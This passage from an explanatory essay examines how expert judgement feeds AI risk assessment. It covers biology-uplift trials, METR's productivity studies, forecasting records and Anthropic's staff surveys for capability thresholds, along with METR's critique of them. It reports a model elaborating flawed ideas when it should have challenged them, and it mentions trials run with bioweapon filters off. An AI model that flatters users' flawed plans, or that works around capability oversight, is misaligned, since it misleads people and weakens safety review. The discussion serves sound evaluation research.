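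AI may weaken the patterns that EPSS relies on. According to Empirical Security's *Latest version of the industry's leading exploitation prediction model* (2026), Anthropic's security teams recommended EPSS as a response to the company's Mythos model and the many vulnerabilities expected to follow, and Empirical trained the fifth version partly with this in mind. If attackers use AI to exploit flaws that were once too much trouble, EPSS will be less accurate until its developers retrain it, because it is fitted to how attackers behaved before. Staff who watch their own networks might notice the change first, and a few months of attack records would be enough to check whether they were right.

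## Hands-on laboratory skill in estimates of biological risk

In biology, unlike in most other areas of AI risk, assessors have to estimate other people's tacit knowledge as well as use their own. Making a biological weapon takes skill as well as instructions, so the danger from a chatbot depends partly on whether it can replace what people normally learn in a laboratory.

A risk model can include hands-on laboratory skill as a probability. In an invented example, an untrained person has a 5 per cent chance of arriving at a sound plan and, given one, a 2 per cent chance of carrying it out, so the overall chance is one in a thousand. If AI raises the first figure to 20 per cent but doesn't change the second, the overall chance becomes four in a thousand. The difficulty of laboratory work keeps that chance low, but it still rises fourfold. Experts disagree most about whether AI can also coach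 people through the practical work, which would raise the second figure too. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, which uses capability tests to estimate yearly deaths from epidemics caused by lone attackers, stresses that such assumptions need better evidence.

### Why instructions may not be enough

In a classic 1995 study, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed nuclear weapons designers and concluded that the work relied on judgement that newcomers acquired from experienced colleagues and from testing real designs. They argued that if a generation passed without such teaching or testing, much of the ability would be lost even if the documents survived, and nuclear weapons might in part become "uninvented".

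Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who study weapons programmes, made similar arguments about biology. Vogel thought that American threat assessments paid too much attention to materials and published methods and too little to the people who make them work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, which *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons* quotes at length, describes weapons development as slow, costly and usually disappointing, however much a state spends. She considers lack of access to specialised knowledge the greatest barrier, because living organisms behave unpredictably and react to how people handle them. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that an AI model cannot pick up delicate laboratory skills from reading the internet, because people learn them from mentors and through muscle and sense memory.

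One reply is that much of this knowledge can be put into words or pictures. Revill and Jefferson argue that information technology had already eroded some of it. Another reply is that the word "tacit" groups easy skills with hard ones. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in weeks without supervision, whereas diagnosing a failure that no manual covers takes years of experience. They think the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. They cite, among other examples, a Norwegian extremist who successfully carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb. However, chemicals are more predictable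 than living things, so his success is only a partial answer to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley.

Laboratory scientists are on both sides of this dispute, so an assessor who decided to trust them would still have to choose which ones to believe. Jia and her co-authors, for example, work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience.

### Test scores and forecasts

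The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, was an attempt to test practical knowledge through written questions about troubleshooting virology laboratory work. Many of the questions include an image. According to *AI and biological risk*, expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 per cent and beat 94 per cent of the experts on questions chosen to suit each expert. Epoch AI considered the test much more informative about real risk than other biology benchmarks because it directly targets tacit knowledge.

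But written questions with gradable answers can cover only knowledge that people can express. The test may therefore capture much of what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, but not physical skill.

In the same year, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 people with strong forecasting records, what such scores would mean for the risk of a human-caused epidemic. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert put the yearly risk of one with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the test. Most participants did not expect that until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then compared o3 with the virologists and found that the model had already reached that level by April 2025.

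The forecasters were thus wrong by at least five years about when a model would reach this score. It is harder to tell whether they also misjudged what the score meant for risk. By the experts' own conditional forecasts, the o3 result should have raised their risk estimates about fivefold. But when Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 experts and forecasters later that year for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the median estimate was again 0.3 per cent. This was a different group, the question also counted outbreaks that did a trillion dollars of damage, and some respondents may not have known about o3. Still, experts seem to have found the score less alarming once a model had achieved it than when it was hypothetical.

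### Novices in the laboratory

Researchers can settle the matter directly by measuring uplift, which is how much better a person performs with an AI system than without it. Nobody can observe the same person under both conditions at once, so researchers compare groups. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two small laboratory trials from 2025. One, by Anthropic with its Claude models, had eight participants and found no evidence of uplift. The other had ten participants, and the group with AI did somewhat better, but the trial was too small to show much.

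*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a far larger trial, which ran from June to August 2025 at Active Site, a nonprofit that tests AI in biology. The trial recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups worked for eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Their only instruction was safety training and a four-hour introduction to AI, and they had to work out for themselves which materials to request.

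The models were the leading ones of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. They ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology requests. GPT-5 became available to participants on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last week.

The five tasks modelled parts of the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a stand-in virus that causes no known disease. The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed all three. The ratio of these rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI greatly reducing the success rate, more than doubling it, or anything in between.

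So few people finished that the trial provided little evidence on its main question. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the actual rates, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The secondary results lean towards a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier, and more of its members completed the step in question for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in an analysis they devised after seeing the results, and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The main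 comparison would have been stronger evidence if more people had finished, but the pooled estimate makes a very large effect from those models unlikely.

Between the second week and the eighth, participants with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it came to think it would have helped them more. Both groups named YouTube their most useful resource, which fits the view that some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

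### Why the novices failed

The trial supports the scholars of weapons programmes less than it first seems to. The models had plenty of book knowledge and the novices still failed, but more than half of the people without AI learned to grow human cells with no teacher. Experts had expected this task to be difficult precisely because people traditionally learn it from a mentor.

In DNA assembly, where far fewer succeeded, participants first had to choose the right pieces from a supplied set and a suitable way to join them, which they could do entirely on a computer. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the AI group's notebooks and chat transcripts in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly. But many had requested several pieces, including wrong ones, and then used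 the wrong ones. In the reanalysis, only 33 used the right pieces in their last attempt, 29 of those also used a suitable method, and 12 people succeeded.

About half of these participants therefore failed before manual skill mattered, often after bad advice from a model. Among the 29 whose choices could have worked, the success rate was 41 per cent. The others would probably have done less well even with better advice, since people who choose correctly may also be more careful at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues also have a stake in the argument, because SecureBio helped produce the virology test whose relevance the trial had called into question. But they showed that an assessor cannot infer from a low overall success rate alone how much of the barrier is manual skill.

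The people relying on the models' knowledge also did not know what to ask. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, and that a novice may not recognise a wrong answer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on computer-based tasks with models of about the same generation. AI raised their accuracy from around 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, multiplying the odds of a right answer by 4.16 (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). On the virology test, they scored 5.1 per cent without AI and 27.7 per cent with it. That was still below o3's score by itself, although the two studies may not have used the same questions.

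The models were similar, so differences between them are unlikely to explain why uplift was so much larger in digital tasks than in the laboratory. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) draws the same contrast between digital analysis and physical work.

### Who was right

Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of the Active Site trial before they were known.

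| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The people with the most hands-on skill made the worst predictions of how many novices would succeed. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. That would be a typical case of fractionated expertise, since knowing how to do something is different from knowing how well a stranger will do it. With only 17 virologists, the estimate is noisy, but the ranking of the three groups held in more than three-quarters of the researchers' simulated samples.

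The virologists seem to have estimated the effect of AI more accurately than the superforecasters. Their medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by about 1.3, close to the pooled estimate of 1.42, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. A ratio of two medians from a small group is weak evidence. Still, a risk assessor needs to know both the success rate and AI's effect on it, and the group that best estimates one may not be the best at estimating the other.

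The scientists who doubted that high test scores meant practical ability were right about the models of mid-2025. Those who trusted the scores were right that the models knew a lot, but wrong if they expected novices to turn all of that knowledge into practical skill. The trial also weakened the strongest version of the tacit-knowledge argument, in which the need for unwritten skill stops nearly everyone, since many beginners learned a supposedly difficult skill in weeks. Because the trial supplied the laboratory, materials and safety training, it provides little evidence about the organisational obstacles that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley emphasised.

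Newer models could change the answer, but the newer evidence comes from written work. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled the novices, and coped better with badly worded questions. Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.4 per cent on the virology test, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The card also describes a trial in which biologists with doctoral-level training spent up to 16 hours writing a complete plan for a difficult virology procedure. Twelve worked with Mythos Preview and ten with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Graders looked for 18 kinds of error that would each have made the plan fail, and found an average of 4.3 in the Mythos Preview group and 6.6 in the Opus 4.6 group. Every plan contained at least one, and Anthropic stresses that even a perfect plan would leave a large gap between writing a procedure and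 carrying it out.

No one appears to have published a completed laboratory trial with 2026 models. After learning the 2025 results, Parry and colleagues' respondents predicted that 7 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11 per cent by 2030. Similar forecasters had badly underestimated how fast models would improve on the virology test, so the low forecast offers little reassurance. Benchmark designers are also making their tests more like real laboratory work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because tests built from published charts and images may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work.

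### From helping to substituting

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards or further review. Anthropic has one threshold for models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and another for models that could help with novel weapons capable of far worse harm than past catastrophes. The novice trials are mainly relevant to the first. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview had crossed that threshold, but it applied strong safeguards anyway.

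Under the original wording, a model met the second threshold if it could "significantly help" a capable group. Anthropic conceded that, read very literally, Mythos Preview and many other models already met this threshold by making people more productive. It had meant something closer to constant access to a world-leading expert, and said it would probably revise the wording. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the updated threshold among its policy changes. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the test is now whether AI can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic maintains that its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet that standard.

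The change moves the line from the easy end of Jia and colleagues' range of skills to the hard end. More than a dozen specialists who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic mostly agreed that it saved time, but none gave it the top rating for uplift. They found that it tended to choose needlessly complicated approaches and to elaborate on flawed ideas when it should have challenged them. These are failures of the judgement that takes scientists years to acquire. Several testers thought the model helped most where the user knew least, but one warned that it may only seem that way because people are worse at spotting errors outside their own field.

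The case for the new wording is good, since a threshold that every useful research tool crosses cannot guide decisions. But the wording does not cover models that make existing experts much faster without replacing any of them, and Anthropic said it was uncertain how much Mythos Preview might do that. The new wording is also harder to test. An evaluator can time a task with and without AI, but to decide whether a model has replaced an expert, someone must first know everything the expert contributed, including what the expert cannot describe.

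## Self-reports and forecasts of AI progress

METR has timed people's work with and without AI and compared the results with what those people believed. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks using the tools of February to June 2025. The developers knew the code well, having worked on their project for an average of five years and made an average of 1,500 changes to it.

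Each developer listed real jobs that needed doing, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin toss then determined whether the developer could use AI for each job. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR also described the trial to outside experts, some of them from leading AI companies, and offered them money for accurate predictions.

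| | Change in working time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' own forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

A job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but the developers thought afterwards that it had taken about 80. The outside experts also wrongly believed that AI saved time, and their estimates were further off. Months of doing the work barely changed the developers' minds.

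The screen recordings help explain the delay. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but had to write prompts, wait for answers and check them. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions. AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well, and they complained that it did not use the project's unwritten knowledge. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made them think they were working faster. But Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence either way.

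The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent more time. It also applies to tools that are now well over a year old, used in large projects whose developers needed little help. Becker and colleagues point out that AI might have saved a lot of time on a small new project or in unfamiliar code.

### What the developers could tell

The developers did each job only once, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, they had no opportunity to learn how much time AI saved, however many hours they spent using it. They were much better at predicting how long jobs would take, on which they had years of feedback. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for jobs with AI and 0.59 for those without. This looks like fractionated expertise within a single task, since the same people could tell a long job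 from a short one but not whether AI would make it longer or shorter.

The developers may still have been good at spotting faults. A developer judging an AI's suggestion can read and run the code, but to estimate the time saved, she has to imagine how long the work would have taken without AI. The trial didn't test whether the developers rejected the right suggestions. But most reported making major changes to the AI's code, so they evidently saw many of its flaws while overestimating its overall usefulness. The OpenAI testers who felt that GPT-4o was slightly off were also reacting to answers they could read. An assessor could reasonably take their unease seriously and still ignore their opinions about how much faster the model made them.

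### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time tasks took by 18 per cent for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more) and by 4 per cent for the new recruits (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more).

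METR does not trust these estimates, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part. Among those who did, between 30 and 50 per cent said they were holding back certain tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand, because the coin toss might rule out AI. Another finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. The experiment therefore probably missed the people and tasks that AI helped most, which would make the estimates too low. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also put people off. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

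The refusals may not be better evidence than the developers' opinions, even though refusing meant turning down paid work. Many developers in the first trial kept using Cursor although AI had slowed that group down, and people may be reluctant to give up a tool because it makes work more pleasant. The change between the two experiments is harder to dismiss, because METR had recruited under the same rule only months earlier, though at three times the pay. The developers' behaviour had left a gap in the formal measurement, so METR relied partly on conversations with participants when it concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than it had a year before.

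### Speed, value and a fourfold gain

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from only 1.4 to 2 times.

Speed and value can differ because people take on extra work when AI makes it faster. A researcher might spend 36 hours of her week on her usual work and 4 hours getting AI to make charts that would have taken her 40 hours by hand. She would then have done 76 hours' worth of work in 40, making her 1.9 times as fast. But if the charts are worth no more to the project than another four hours of her usual work, her week is no more valuable than before. METR considers value closer to what matters for judging whether AI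 is accelerating AI research, though it is harder to estimate.

Even the lower figures are open to doubt, because only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied and nobody measured the respondents' actual output. METR looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could examine public work from two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

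METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other subgroup. They may have known about the 2025 trial and sensibly lowered their estimates, or lowered them too far. They may also do different work from other respondents, or have less freedom to switch to tasks where AI is most useful. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. If it is right, people can learn to correct for a known error in their judgement, even without feedback on their own cases. But staff who had absorbed their employer's scepticism would give the same low answers, and the survey results alone are not enough to distinguish the two.

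Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 employees from the company's research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Anthropic's Mythos Preview model as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because of METR's findings, but considered the overall claim plausible. It also reported, as a more objective measure, that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

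Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had objected to the fourfold figure when it appeared in the model's system card, arguing in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that the claim could mean several different things. It might mean that AI is as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including thinking and attending meetings. It might also mean that AI is as useful as having four times as many employees, or that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without it. The first claim is much stronger than the others, since a company with four times the staff also has more people to coordinate. Redwood guessed, with low confidence, that the speedup in the first sense was about 1.55 times.

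The difference matters because a gain in staff speed feeds into how fast AI itself improves. In Redwood's rough model, making staff *L* times as fast, with the same computing power for experiments, multiplies the rate of algorithmic progress by *L* to the power of 0.55. Better algorithms account for about two-thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for the rest, so the overall multiplier is:

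(2/3) × L^0.55 + 1/3

AI progress becomes about 1.75 times as fast if *L* is 4, but only about 1.18 times as fast if *L* is 1.55. Redwood wrote that if it believed the stronger version of the fourfold gain, its median estimate of the time until AI could fully automate coding would fall from four years to about 1.3.

But Redwood's exponent is also a guess. Redwood considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would put the multiplier for a fourfold gain between 1.3 and 2.1. It also had no measurements from inside Anthropic to support its figure of 1.55. Its strongest criticism is of the question's wording, because respondents who interpret "productivity" differently can give different answers even if they agree about what AI does for them. Anthropic's later account is a little clearer, since it specifies output on the kinds of projects staff would have worked on anyway.

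METR recommends that AI companies put such questions to managers or people who study productivity. Redwood would rather ask employees who understand the different definitions and have thought about them in detail.

### Specialists and generalists as forecasters

Forecasts about AI are easier to check than feelings about productivity, because many have a date and a definite outcome. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected predictions from 169 people, some of them subject specialists and others superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* analyses the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025. Four concerned AI performance on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), QuALITY (questions about long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, in which AI reached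 gold-medal level in July 2025.

| What happened | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the experts by less, but this does not show that the experts had special insight. On green technology, the experts were further off. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. If experts generally expect their own field to advance quickly, that would explain both results. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

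Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple formal models, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to show an advantage over extending the trend. Failing to beat such simple models is a poor result for tacit knowledge, although many of the questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events, which suited those models.

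More recent evidence comes from a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists and other specialists, along with superforecasters and members of the public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on a hard programming benchmark would be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

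The panel's next forecast looked too low even sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Respondents forecast the time horizon AI would reach on METR's software tasks, at 80 per cent success, by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR put Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Superforecasters also expected AI to reach eight hours by 2028, two years earlier than experts did, so experts no longer consistently expected faster progress than superforecasters. The institute does not appear to have published an overall comparison of the panel's accuracy by group.

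AI's progress in mathematics surprised most forecasters. In its first report, the panel gave a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would help to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions with a million-dollar reward. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that more than a thousand AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem of this kind. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. The researchers surveyed had all published at leading conferences, so knowing how AI systems work evidently didn't help them much with this forecast.

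Some forecasts have been accurate or too optimistic, however. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses 421 people's predictions for the end of 2025. Most of them had some experience in AI and expected rapid progress. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7 per cent. They were slightly too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified (88 per cent forecast, 80.9 actual) but too pessimistic about a cybersecurity benchmark (62 per cent forecast, 82 actual). They also greatly underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, forecasting $16 billion when the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

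Some forecasters expected too much. The scenario *AI 2027* imagined AI taking over AI research within a few years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found that measured progress had been running at about 65 per cent of the predicted speed, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. Practitioners who expect fast progress thus have a mixed record, with errors in both directions. The biology experts who thought AI would not match teams of virologists until after 2030 underestimated the pace of progress.

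Accuracy on short-term forecasts is also a poor guide to whom to believe on catastrophic risk. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run dangers.

### Who noticed the faster progress of 2026

On 14 January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra made a median prediction that AI would reach a time horizon of 24 hours, at 50 per cent success, by the end of the year. The best model's time horizon was then about five hours. Extending the trend gave a little under 20 hours, but she went higher because progress seemed to have sped up recently. In March, by then working at METR, she wrote in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that her forecast already looked much too low. METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could handle tasks of about 12 hours, and she now expected more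 than 100 hours by the end of December.

Cotra had reacted to a measurement, but she used judgement to decide how much to trust it. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model properly. She gave more weight to the model's having solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least some of the time, and to examples of AI agents writing large programs such as a web browser. In November, METR measured leading models at about a working week, which is well above her January median but below her revised figure, though the year is not quite over.

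In August, Cotra reviewed ten other predictions from January. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) concludes that AI was reaching such milestones 30 to 50 per cent faster than she had expected. It was far ahead in mathematics but still far from being able to organise a wedding by itself. She warned that she had chosen the milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and that such milestones also tend to be easier for AI.

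Dated forecasts give little sign that hands-on users sensed the acceleration before the measurements showed it. If they had, their predictions from late 2025 should have become bolder. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25 per cent to about 15. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* then raised it to just under 30 per cent, after two successive sets of new models had exceeded expectations. Its evidence included both benchmarks and other impressions of the models. The *AI 2027* forecasters also brought their dates forward in early 2026. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one of them moved his median date for AI coders becoming more valuable to a company than all its human coders from late 2029 to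 mid-2028, partly because of METR's new data.

METR's own staff were cautious too. A comment on the prediction-market page *Best AI time horizon by August 2026* reports an informal poll of ten of them, who gave an average 29 per cent chance that models would pass 32 hours by the end of the year. They worked more directly with the measurements than almost anyone, but ten answers in a comment are weak evidence. The best sign that users noticed early is still that developers refused to give up AI in late 2025, and even that began after the new coding agents were widely available.

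Many practitioners may nevertheless remember having felt the change coming. Such memories are unreliable because of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as having been more predictable than it was. In METR's spring 2026 survey, people estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. METR found this consistent with what people had reported in earlier studies, so these memories had not obviously shifted. But METR had not asked the same people in 2025, and if the estimates people made then were inflated, memories that match them are inflated too.

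Selective memory also affects which forecasters look wise. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw AI's progress in mathematics. Schmidt made his prediction in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed it as fantasy. Nobody has counted how many equally bold predictions failed and were forgotten. Todd also thinks AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, because what they expected in six months typically took six to eighteen. That is useful, but a fair test would need all of their predictions, recorded before the outcomes were known.

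METR hopes to survey the same people again and compare what they predicted with what they later report. Its median respondent in 2026 predicted that AI would make their work 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027. If respondents report the same figure then, their answers will be consistent, but METR would still have to measure their work to find out whether they were right.

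## Staff judgement in decisions about safety thresholds

Anthropic has also relied on its employees' opinions to decide whether a new model had crossed a capability threshold for AI research. A model that could do the work of Anthropic's own researchers might greatly speed up the development of more powerful models. Anthropic also treats this ability as an early sign that AI could automate research in other fields, including dangerous ones. For the models it released between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, the practical question was whether Claude could replace an entry-level researcher at the company.

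Anthropic had tests of whether a model could carry out research tasks by itself, but most were saturated by February 2026, when it released Claude Opus 4.6. Such tests are easier than the job, so a model that fails them probably can't do the job, but passing doesn't show that it can. Once Claude passed, the tests could no longer show that it was below the threshold, and Anthropic turned to people who had used the model in their own work.

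A junior researcher has to notice when an experiment has gone wrong, work out what a vague request means and know when to ask for help. No test covered much of this, so it made sense to ask the staff, who knew the job from doing it or supervising others and had seen where the model fell short.

### Three surveys

| Model | Staff surveyed | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 7 | Can the model completely automate a junior researcher's work? | Nobody said yes |
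| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | Could it be a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it? | 11 chose "unlikely" at first and 15 after follow-up; one never answered directly |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 18 | Is it such a replacement already, or could it become one within three months? | One said it already was; four gave it a 50 per cent chance within three months |

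The questions differ too much for the answers to show a trend. Staff who assessed Sonnet 4.5 had to judge only what the model could already do. For Opus 4.6, they also had to predict how much it would improve with better scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. The researchers could learn about Claude's present abilities because they often saw within minutes whether its code worked, but they had far less feedback on what three months of better scaffolding could add to a new model.

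Anthropic did not discuss the question with the survey respondents for Mythos Preview, but it suspected that doing so would have lowered the numbers, as it had for Opus 4.6. Anthropic placed the model below the threshold mainly because staff had used it extensively in their daily work and it did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. That judgement may well have been right, but a general impression is even harder for an outsider to check than a survey.

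### METR's objections to the Opus 4.6 survey

METR examined Anthropic's argument about Opus 4.6 in March and April 2026. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR agreed that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but considered Anthropic's evidence, mainly the survey, inadequate to establish this. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on that evidence alone.

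One of the more serious problems was that the lowest answer available on the crucial question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was one in a thousand and another who thought it was 45 per cent would both have chosen it. Even if every respondent had chosen it, they could all have believed there was a substantial chance of crossing the threshold. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1 per cent" or letting people enter any percentage.

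Five of the 16 respondents at first chose an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic sent these five direct messages and concluded that they had either had an easier or different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so if some of the other 11 had imagined a threshold harder than the real one, nobody would have found out. Correcting mistakes in only one direction biases the total even if every correction is right. METR also pointed out that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think this had happened here, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

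One of the five participants never directly said that the model fell below the threshold, but Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model met it. Anthropic told METR that this person had clearly been answering a different question. METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", and expected the company to correct its report.

The wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. The survey's title referred to ASL-4, the stricter safety level at stake, and staff read in the introduction that their answers would be one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The crucial question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR rated the wording, the follow-ups and the small sample as minor issues. It was more concerned about the coarse answers and about whether staff could judge AI's effect on their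 work at all, given how far the developers in its 2025 trial had misjudged their own speed.

Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument, because AI could greatly speed up research without completely replacing any researcher. For example, AI might write all the code, run every experiment and analyse the results, while people only chose the overall direction. Staff could then truthfully answer that the model was no substitute for a colleague, even though progress might be far faster than before. METR also wanted an explicit argument for treating AI research as an early indicator for other sciences, since a model might become dangerous in another field first.

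METR based its confidence that the risk was low largely on evidence from outside the report. It had run its own evaluations of Opus 4.6, and the public had used the model for months without any credible account of it automating a dangerous field of science. Developers don't have months of public use to consider when deciding whether to release a model, so Anthropic would need evidence it could gather beforehand for its next decision.

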